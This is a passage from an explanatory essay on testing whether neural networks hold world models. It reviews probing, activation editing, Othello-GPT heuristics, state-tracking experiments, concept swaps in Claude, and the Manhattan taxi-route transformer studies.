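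None of this rules out that the network stores "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as separate items, because a flexible enough formula could fit those too. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting the formula, such as every sentence with *scientist* as its subject, and tested it on those pairs. If the network stored each pair separately, the formula could only match the leftover words to the leftover roles by chance, with a probability of $1/n!$ for $n$ missing pairs. It did much better than that on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The same test could settle whether a system records the room and the latest move separately or as compounds, which the sparsity penalty cannot do.

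This is only half of what recombination requires, because a network could build familiar combinations from shared parts and still be unable to build a new one. The researchers withheld the new pairs from the formula, but all of them may have been in GPT-OSS's training data. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier networks that were trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject and often failed when it appeared as an object.

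Grammatical roles such as subject and object describe the sentence, but a world model has to represent the event. "The cats chased the dogs" and "the dogs were chased by the cats" have different subjects, but the cats do the chasing in both. If the model used the same vector for the chaser's role in both sentences, that would be better evidence that it represents what happened.

### Turning a list into a map

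A researcher who suspects that a dictionary's features reflect a map should begin by predicting entries that weren't used to form the hypothesis. In the maze network, one could use the directions of most of the openings to estimate what each cell contributes, predict the directions of the remaining openings from those estimates, and compare the predictions with the dictionary. Repeating the test with shuffled cells and with an untrained network would provide baselines. The predictions should also hold for a second dictionary of a different size. Its entries may split, but a relation in the activations shouldn't depend on how finely an autoencoder divides them.

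To test dynamics, a researcher has to change a state and then let the network take a step. Suppose the walker is in room A, and the researcher replaces the "in room A" feature with "in room D" and then gives the move "east". In the position system, "in room C" becomes active. In the pattern system, the next detector to activate depends on the recorded moves, so the edit has no effect after the step. A researcher could run the same kind of test on a model trained on taxi routes by replacing the feature for the current street and checking which street's feature becomes active next.

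Showing that a network uses the relations between its features requires editing one of those relations. In the maze network, a researcher could alter the part shared by the features for all the openings at one cell, so that the network treats those openings as belonging to a different cell. If the network uses these features as a map, every route through that cell should change to suit the altered maze, and routes elsewhere should stay the same.

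## Telling rules of change from local heuristics

A network can represent the correct room after every move without having a rule for getting from one room to the next. It might work out each room from scratch using the recent moves, as the pattern system does. Even accurately decoding the room from the network is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than finding the rule that updates the network's representation of the room.

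### The test in symbols

Let $h_t$ be the activations after $t$ moves, $g$ a probe that reads the room, and $m_{t+1}$ the next move. Let $U$ be the true update rule, which for the four rooms is the table of eight steps. The network's states follow the rule if

$$g(h_{t+1}) = U\big(g(h_t),\, m_{t+1}\big).$$

The left side is the room read from the network's state after it processes the move. The right side is the room the table lists for that move, starting from the room read before the move. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) applies the same kind of test to how phrases combine and calls the size of the mismatch homomorphism error.

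If the probe is right before and after the move, the equation holds however the network arrived at the two states. The pattern system therefore passes on every walk of up to three moves. It fails on "south, east, west, east", because the third move leaves the walker in D and $U(\text{D}, \text{east}) = \text{C}$, but the detector for B fires next. So the test is informative only on cases that the suspected heuristics don't cover. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) look for such cases in chess by generating legal games designed to make a model predict an illegal next move.

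Like a probe, a test of dynamics needs a baseline. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on symbols produced by a hidden process with four states, sorted their activations into four clusters, and compared the transition rates between clusters with the process's true transition probabilities. When the symbols made the hidden state easy to guess, the mismatch was 0.114, where 0 is perfect. Shuffling the cluster labels raised it to 0.379, but an untrained network scored 0.120, almost the same as the trained ones. The order of the symbols already reflects the transitions, and random weights preserve much of that information. With less revealing symbols, the trained networks scored 0.221 and the untrained ones 0.271, so training had improved the match.

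### A bag of heuristics

The most serious alternative to a rule of change is a large collection of local heuristics, each linking a narrow pattern to an answer or a partial fact. Each heuristic may often be wrong, but if hundreds contribute to each prediction, their errors can cancel out, so that both the decoded board and the predicted moves are almost always right.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence of local heuristics in Othello-GPT. One rule in the first two layers assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The network's estimate for a square often swung back and forth between layers, as it would if the network were combining many unreliable rules. Some neurons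 mainly tracked how many moves had been played, which helps predict legal moves because corners rarely become legal early in the game.

Other neurons detected the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly, and 90.6% by a looser standard. Their best guess was that the network had learned only a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it.

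A year later, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then replaced well-described neurons in several layers at once with their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

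They also switched off only the neurons linked to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes H3 legal. Across the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of positions with the targeted pattern, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to reach the same prediction.

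### When local rules add up to the true rule

Othello-GPT may still have a world model, even though its heuristics are local. Each entry in the position system's table is just as local, but together the entries amount to a rule of change because they cover every legal move from every room and the result of one entry is the starting point for the next. Whether a set of local rules amounts to a rule of change therefore depends on how much of the domain it covers and whether its results combine correctly.

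*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates the board, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. A finite list of local checks is enough to apply the constraint. Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 would make a move to one of the four centre squares legal, but those squares are never empty. A network with a detector for each of the other 960 could identify the legal moves on any board, including boards that weren't in its training data. If the 90.6% is a share of all 1,036 patterns, it comes to about 98% of the 960 needed.

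A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues makes a related point about ordinary software. A program that checks legal moves with a few loops runs as a long series of local checks. If a machine did all the checks at once, they would look like many unrelated rules, even though a short program generated them.

The decision trees are also weaker evidence for the sceptic than they seem, because they test the contents of squares. They worked about as well when the researchers took those contents from the network's own representation of the board. A neuron that responds to "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" needs such a representation and can't replace it. Most of the neurons with good trees are in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board to find legal moves, so they are weak evidence about how it updates the board. The rule about A4 is better evidence for the sceptic because it is part of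 the update and could not be an entry in a correct table, since it ignores who owns the discs.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly distinguishes heuristics that work in a narrow range of situations from those that work in a wide one. Its example is BERT, a language model that tended to judge that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. By that rule, "the dogs chased the cats" follows from "the cats chased the dogs". The rule often works on ordinary pairs of sentences, but it fails when word order matters.

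Heuristics that cover a problem can still give the wrong answer if their outputs combine badly, as sometimes happens in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B solves problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron fires when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to heuristics of this kind. Accuracy on the problems a heuristic applied to started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points when they switched off its neurons. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The researchers think heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but that no set of them is likely to work for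 all of arithmetic.

### Combining moves without visiting every state

The position system finds each new room from the previous one, but a transformer can't do this for many steps in a row. If it finishes representing the board in layer 6, only the layers above 6 can use that board to process the next move, but the next board should also be finished by layer 6. Updating the board one move at a time could take 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The lack of a step-by-step update is therefore not evidence that the network relies on heuristics.

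In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through as many as 100 rearrangements. Some models learned an alternative method, which combines neighbouring rearrangements first in pairs, then in fours, then in eights, so that seven rounds are enough for 100. The same method works in the four rooms. "South, east" moves the walker one row south and one column east, and "west, east" changes nothing, so the four moves together lead from A to C. The system never has to work out that the walker was in D after the third move.

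Other models first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then identified the correct order among the remaining ones by combining rearrangements. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but those that used the even-or-odd shortcut generally failed sooner. A single network can therefore combine a heuristic with a rule, and even the rule may work only on some inputs.

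In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) looked for step-by-step updates in Qwen3-4B, a general language model. The prompts described containers being emptied or filled with a colour. For each action, Yang fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the activations before the action to those after it, then tested the map on containers not used in the fitting. Error was scaled so that 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. In layer 28, the average error was 0.52 for one action. For two actions, applying their maps in turn gave an error of 0.81, while a single map fitted to both actions together gave 0.44. A probe could still read the container's state with 83% accuracy, and editing that state changed the model's answers.

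Yang's method had recovered the maps almost exactly from artificial data built to contain them, so the procedure didn't cause the failure. But the experiment tested only linear maps at the last token of the prompt. A model also has little need to combine actions in this task, because a container's final colour depends only on the last action. The result is evidence against one simple form of update in one model, and that model could still use a different form.

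### Moves that break the rules

Someone who follows a game should notice an illegal move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tested Othello-GPT on moves that broke one of three rules: play on an empty square, trap at least one opposing disc, and play only on your own turn. It compared legal and illegal moves that followed the same earlier moves. A linear probe on the activations after the move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

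The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. Illegal moves tended to produce smaller shifts. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure picked out the illegal one 68% of the time, or 75% with features from a sparse autoencoder. The shifts may be smaller simply because the network has less to update, since a legal move always flips at least one disc and a move that traps nothing flips none. Comparing illegal moves with legal moves that flip only one disc would help distinguish this effect from a response to the broken rule.

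A third experiment comes closer to testing the update itself. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc. They used a probe to read the disc's owner from the activations after each move. The probe's odds for one owner over the other differed more than a million-fold between the two moves. Since the earlier moves and the player were the same in each pair, only the choice of move could have caused the difference.

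This shows that the network updates the right disc, but not how. The board probe was more than 99% accurate, so a large difference was almost guaranteed, and a set of accurate heuristics would produce one too. The positions also came from ordinary random games, where heuristics should do well. When the network played 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 885 contained no illegal move. The other 115 would be a good place to look for gaps in its rules.

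### One network with two sets of rules

Another way to study a rule is to change it while keeping the board the same. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines each game by a starting board, a rule for legal moves and an update rule. One variant, NoMidFlip, differs from ordinary Othello only in its update rule, which flips just the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The two games produce the same board until a move traps three or more discs in one line. The same sequence of moves can then lead to different boards, and so different legal moves.

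Chawla and colleagues trained one network on 20 million sequences from each game, without labelling which game a sequence came from. It predicted moves almost perfectly in both. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's board in the other nearly as well as probes trained on that game, so the network largely uses one representation of the board for both. The more often the two update rules disagreed about a square, the more the directions for that square differed between the games.

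A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 selected between the rules. The researchers tested it on sequences that were still legal in both games, looking at the next moves legal in only one. Of the probability on those moves, 48% went to the ones legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised this to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same intervention on a neighbouring attention head had no effect.

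This circuit may choose between boards the network has already computed, because a similar edit in layer 5 changed the predicted moves but hardly changed the decoded board. The choice seems to come earlier for DelFlank, a more distant variant in which trapped discs disappear and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. Very few DelFlank games look like ordinary Othello for long. On sequences that were legal in both, a probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate in layer 5, compared with 99% for the ordinary board. Pushing layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, so this edit did affect how the network computed the board.

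A third variant kept the rules of Othello but gave every square a new token. The directions for its squares did not align with those for ordinary Othello, but a single rotation made the two sets match almost perfectly. This could mean that the network has one abstract board, as Chawla and colleagues conclude, but two separate copies of the same rules could produce a similar match. The researchers trained each network only once. Their experiments show that different rules can share a board and that the network can switch between those rules, but each update rule could still consist of many local heuristics.

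### The result that would separate them

In the four rooms, even very long walks can't always distinguish a rule of change from heuristics. Whether the number of moves is odd or even narrows the room to two, and the last move settles which:

| Last move | Odd number of moves | Even number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| East | B | C |
| South | D | C |
| West | D | A |
| North | B | A |

These eight rules give the right room on every legal walk from A, however long, so they pass the test in symbols even though none of them uses the previous room. Neurons that track the number of moves, like those in Othello-GPT, could provide half of the information these rules use.

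The edit from room A to room D, used to test dictionary features for dynamics, can also distinguish these rules from the position system. The researcher makes the edit at the starting room, in a layer early enough for the network to use it when processing later moves, and then gives the moves "east, north, west". From A, the second move would run into a wall, but from D the walk leads through C and B to A. A network with a rule of change should therefore represent C, then B, then A. The eight rules would give B, then A, then D, because they ignore the starting room. A network that combines moves in groups would also pass, since it adds their total effect to the edited start.

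A trained network may use both rules of change and local heuristics, so the researcher should repeat the test from every starting room and record which steps go wrong. If errors occur at one particular step, such as going east from D, regardless of the earlier moves, the network probably lacks that entry in its table. If the errors depend on the last few moves, it is probably using a heuristic.

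## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A network could have a map with the right relations, update it correctly after every move, and still not use it to produce its answers. To show that the network uses the map, a researcher has to change the map and see whether the answers change.

### Editing a state and editing a relation

Most interventions edit one state, such as the current room. The pattern system also passes tests of this kind on short walks, so a successful edit may show only that a detector affects the output, without showing that the network uses any relation between that detector and the others.

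To edit a relation, the researcher changes the links between states but not the states themselves. Suppose we add a search for shortest routes to the position system, then remove the step between $b$ and $c$ from its table. The shortest route between B and C should grow from one move to three. The distances between the other five pairs of rooms should stay the same, although A to C and B to D should each lose one of their two shortest routes. The predicted doors should change only in B and C.

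A random disturbance is unlikely to produce that pattern, but the researcher should check how often it does:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{predicted change} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{predicted change} \mid \text{random edit of equal size}).$$

Random edits are a lenient control because many point in directions that hardly affect later layers. A stricter control is to remove a different step, such as the one between $a$ and $d$. This edit should change a different set of routes.

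A trained network may store a relation in its weights, as with the position system's table. It may also store one in the arrangement of its activations, for example if the difference between a country's vector and its capital's vector is about the same for every country. Editing activations can change only the second kind of relation.

### Edits that mislead

An edit can change the output through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Suppose the activations include two numbers, $u$ and $w$. On ordinary walks, $u$ is 1 in the eastern column and −1 in the western column, while $w$ is always 0. No later layer uses $u$, but a later layer would treat a negative $w$ as meaning that the door to the west is shut.

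A probe along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ reads the walker's column perfectly, because $u$ is 1 in the eastern column and −1 in the western one, while $w$ stays at 0. To make a walker in the east look like one in the west, the researcher reverses the reading along that direction. This moves the activations from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, and the network stops predicting a move west. The prediction changes only because the edit sets $w$ to −1, which never happens on a real walk. The network doesn't use $u$, but the researcher could wrongly conclude from the probe and the edit that it does. Copying in the activations from a real walk in the western column, $(-1, 0)$, would have prevented this mistake, because the prediction would have stayed the same.

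A large edit may make a network fail because the resulting activations are unlike any it has processed before, whatever property the researcher meant to change. Lower accuracy after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that property. An answer that is wrong for the real situation but right for the edited one is much better evidence, because disrupting the network rarely produces such an answer.

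An edit can also fail even though the network uses the property. If the network stores the room in two places and the researcher edits only one, later layers can read the other. The researcher can check for this with a new probe on a later layer. If that probe still finds the old room, the network has probably recovered it from another copy, and the researcher may have to edit several layers or token positions at once.

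### Matching the world or matching the text

Suppose a language model's answers depend on relations among its internal states for countries and cities. Those relations match the world, but they may also match patterns in text, which reflect the world. Williams argues that the match with the world could then be a side effect. The model might succeed because its states match how people use place names, with geography playing no part beyond shaping that use.

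Williams proposes separately strengthening or weakening the structure's match with the world and its match with the text. If the model uses the match with the world, strengthening that match should improve performance more than strengthening the match with the text, and weakening it should reduce performance more. The test works only where the two matches differ. In France, the capital is also the most mentioned city, so the same edit would strengthen both. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria as likely exceptions, since writers probably mention Sydney and Lagos more often than Canberra and Abuja.

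Suppose one layer finds a city by adding a fixed vector to the vector for the country. For Australia, the researcher makes two edits of equal size, one moving the result closer to Canberra and the other closer to Sydney. The researcher can't tell from a single prompt what the layer normally does, because the Canberra edit will help with "The capital of Australia is" regardless. The researcher has to average the edits' effects over all the contexts in which the layer contributes, including sentences about parliament, embassies, airports and beaches.

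| Edit | If the layer serves to track capitals | If it serves to track the most mentioned city |
|---|---|---|
| Result moves closer to Canberra | Average success rises | Average success falls |
| Result moves closer to Sydney | Average success falls | Average success rises |

However, the test depends on how accurately it describes the patterns in the text. Sydney may appear near "Australia" more often than Canberra does, but the word most likely to follow "The capital of Australia is" is probably still "Canberra". A model that had learned only which city follows "the capital of" would almost always agree with the facts. The test could distinguish this from knowledge of the facts only where many writers are wrong or the facts have recently changed. A result that rules out simple co-occurrence would not rule out this stronger alternative.

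### What counts as success

Williams's test also needs a standard of success, and the obvious ones, such as whether an answer is true and whether it matches what most people would write, can give different results. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and the model gets no further training. If someone then asks for the capital and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer is false but is still what most people would write.

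Williams settles such cases by asking what shaped the behaviour. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past because such things were usually food, so catching a pellet is a failure. Pretraining adjusts a model according to which token came next, whether or not the text was true. By that standard, "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has only been pretrained. Fine-tuning on human ratings can reward answers because they are true, so for a fine-tuned model "Warsaw" may be a failure.

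A pretrained model might still rely on the facts. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first find the correct capital and then predict the writer's mistake. Williams argues that we should judge an edit to such a model by whether it makes the actual next words more probable.

Others would choose a different standard. Harding, as cited by Williams, proposes that the experimenter choose a task and then check whether an edit makes the model worse at it. Williams wants a task that doesn't depend on the experimenter's interpretation. But training history may not provide a clean one, because raters reward what they believe. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw", and fine-tuning would reinforce that answer. An experimenter can avoid part of the dispute by scoring every edit both for truth and for the probability of the actual text. If the scores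 disagree, the conclusion depends on the choice of standard.

### Two early experiments

Williams draws on two studies of small models that are now several generations old. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looks at how GPT2-Medium names capitals. When the model answered a question about Poland, its leading candidate in layer 18 was "Poland". The next layer added a vector, and the leading candidate became "Warsaw".

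Merullo and colleagues inserted that vector while the model read nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated several times. The text contained no request for a capital, but "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across countries, the correct capital typically moved from about 10th place to 3rd, and it became the top answer in 21.3% of cases. The edit had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which the researchers suspected was because the model had only weak associations for rarely mentioned countries. They also had to replace the output of several layers at once, which suggests that the model normally builds up the change gradually.

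Adding the same vector produces different capitals for different countries, so later layers seem to respond to a relation that many country-capital pairs share. We would have no reason to expect this if the model only had a separate detector for each country. But the edit doesn't show whether the model succeeds because that relation matches the world or because it matches the text.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing the match. They built on the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark had found by training probes to read a city's coordinates from two other models. They then edited GPT-Neo's activations to move the probe's reading towards or away from the city's true location, and asked the model to name the city's country. Edits towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from it reduced accuracy to nearly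 zero.

Chen and colleagues thought that the model might already have been close to its best. The imbalance could also come from the edits. Steps towards the true location shrink as they approach it. With a linear probe and squared error, each step away is larger than the last, so the activations can soon leave their normal range. The near-total failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the model relied on the coordinates.

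Another of their experiments is harder to explain as damage. They edited the activations for Tokyo so that the probe gave the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier they had trained on the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea, but not enough to change the final answer. Because the scores came from this classifier, the experiment shows that location affects later activations, but not that it changes what the model writes.

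Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although neither model had been fine-tuned on human ratings. Williams's other objection is that they changed only the match with geography, so the experiment couldn't compare it with a match to patterns in text.

### Maps that models build but do not use

A model can use a map for one task but not for another. Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model along the map it had formed of a grid of arbitrary words. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use maps of similar grids, and of lines of words, for anything besides continuing the walk.

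Researchers gave open models a long sequence of words, each next to the previous one on a grid, and asked for a valid next word. The models usually succeeded when the sequence was at the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Their activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases, so a worse internal map doesn't explain the difference.

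In a harder task, the models saw a walk followed by six examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and then had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open models were right about 40% of the time. This is a poor score, because the examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, and a random guess among the other three would be right a third of the time.

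When Lepori and colleagues gave each word's coordinates in the prompt, some of the models were right more than 75% of the time, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The activations for the words also mirrored the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Part of the difficulty may therefore be that the map didn't carry over to the later tokens, where the task required it.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 could write out their reasoning before answering, and they did better on lines of words, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates, and without them they could often say that the words formed a grid. These models are from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The experiment still shows why a claim that a model uses a structure has to specify the task. A successful edit during the walk doesn't guarantee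 that the model can use the same map to answer the next question.

### One edit and many questions

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence of more flexible use in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that a model could put into words if asked. They compared these states to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes.

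Their method measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, then averages over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a token's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say that token at some point. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the parts of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. To swap two concepts, they exchange the activations' readings along the two concepts' directions and leave the rest unchanged.

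In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

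Swapping the middle step, the animal, took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then finds its number of legs. This makes it less likely that the spider direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

The researchers also tried one edit on many questions. After they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent to questions about France. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the edit succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best on countries and worst on numbers. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active along its direction. The model may store numbers in another form, so the failures on numbers don't show that it has no reusable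 state for them.

Controls make it unlikely that just any large edit would have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find vectors for concepts, and split each vector into a part in the J-space and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, then tested how edits of equal size changed its report of what it was thinking of. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainders. The 5% effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space readings at their original values, so swapping the remainders had apparently worked by changing the J-space later on.

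The same experiments show how an edit can miss a second copy of the information. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that routine writing doesn't depend on the J-space. But they made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage itself. Under either explanation, a researcher who tested only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the edited state.

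Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard the swaps as evidence that the information is available for flexible use. They also point out that the brain can sustain activity on its own, while a transformer mostly reacts to its input. Its successive layers and its own written output can partly compensate for this. The spider result is therefore limited evidence of decoupling, because the prompt doesn't mention the animal but still determines which animal it is.

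*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. That objection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that the model uses the structure, because that claim's predictions can fail, and did in 116 of the 192 standard swaps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results.

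The experiments mostly replace one concept with another, which is the more important limit for the question of a world model. A model with a single state for France, connected separately to Paris, French and Europe, would pass the test on many questions without representing how countries are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. A test of those connections could use a story in which a spider chases an ant. The researcher would swap the animals' roles in the model's internal state but leave both concepts active, then ask who is in danger, who is in front and how many legs the pursuer has. If the model uses the relation, all three answers should change, but it should still say that spiders have eight legs.

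## A taxi-route model judged by behaviour and by mechanism

In 2024, researchers concluded that transformers trained on taxi routes had not learned a coherent map of Manhattan. In September 2026, another group examined the activations of one of those transformers and found that they represented almost every intersection. Both groups studied the same weights, so they disagree mainly about what the network's mistakes mean.

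### Three sets of routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gave an origin, a destination, the moves between them (such as north or south-west) and an end marker. The networks never received coordinates or street names.

The researchers trained three networks, each on a different dataset. The first dataset contained 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after adding simulated traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, which took a random street at every intersection.

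For pairs of places not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. Almost every top prediction was a legal move. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection 91%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three networks, compared with 10% in an untrained one.

The legal-move score is weak evidence of a map. In the four rooms, a system that always reverses the latest move never makes an illegal move, because a walker who has just gone east can always go back west. Vafa and colleagues give another example, a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, someone who picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill early.

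Manhattan is harder because one-way streets often prevent a driver from turning back, and a random choice among the eight directions would be legal only about 27% of the time. But many intersections have the same exits. Beckmann and colleagues later counted 104 different sets of exits among about 4,500 intersections. A network that represented only which set applied could always output a legal move without representing the current location.

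### Same place, same futures

Vafa and colleagues based a stricter test on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that a model accepts after history $s$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ end in the same state, a correct model has

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

If they end in different states, at least one continuation should be in only one of the two sets. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1%.

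The *compression* score measures how often the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. The two *distinction* scores, recall and precision, use histories that end in different states. Some continuations are valid after only one of the two histories, and recall is the share of these that the model accepts after that history only. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

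The four rooms show what each score detects. The table compares the next moves that three systems allow after two walks.

| Two walks | Rooms | Correct result | Position system | Pattern system | Reversing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "east, south" and "south, east" | C and C | same moves | same | same | different (wrong) |
| "south, east" and "south, east, west, east" | C and C | same moves | same | different (wrong) | same |
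| "east" and "south, east, west, east" | B and C | different moves | different | same (wrong) | same (wrong) |

The first two rows test compression and the third tests distinction. In the first row, the reversing system allows only north after one walk and only west after the other. Both moves are legal in C, so checking whether its top prediction is legal would never reveal the problem.

For the taxi networks, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. Their scores were much lower than their legal-move scores suggested:

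| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network told different places apart almost perfectly, but half the time it didn't treat two routes to the same place alike. The compression test is strict, however, because it samples 30 complete continuations after one route and fails the pair if any move in any of them is too improbable after the other. If each continuation had a 97.7% chance of passing, the pair would pass only about half the time. Lowering the probability threshold to one in a million raised the network's compression score to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because almost any move then counted as acceptable.

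A trained network can do well on these tests. Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction, while a version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Language models of the time did poorly when the tests were applied to seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

### Routes that imply impossible streets

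Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's output. They had the network write 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections, then traced the routes on the real map. Where a route made a move that no real street allowed, their algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue furthest. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they instead drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, it was much closer to the real one.

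In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said that the network is "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". The control with random errors doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover a network that has a correct map but sometimes tracks its position wrongly. Suppose the position system's variable jumps from $b$ to $c$ while the walker is in B. The system will predict a door to the north and then continue as if the walker were in C. A map drawn from its predictions would include a door that isn't in its table. After a random error in a correct route, by contrast, the following moves still start from the right place.

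In the last test, the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. When they replaced 75% of moves, the random-walk network still completed 74% of its routes if the replacements were random, and 51% if they were always the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability. The networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes completed none.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The published results show a similar drop only in the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes, and it came from replacing 1% of moves while every street stayed open. The network trained on random walks completed at least 99% of its routes under the same conditions.

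When 1% of moves were replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. A typical shortest route has just under 40 moves, so the replacements would affect at most about a third of rides, which is close to the size of the drop. One unexpected turn therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes it affected.

### Looking for the map inside

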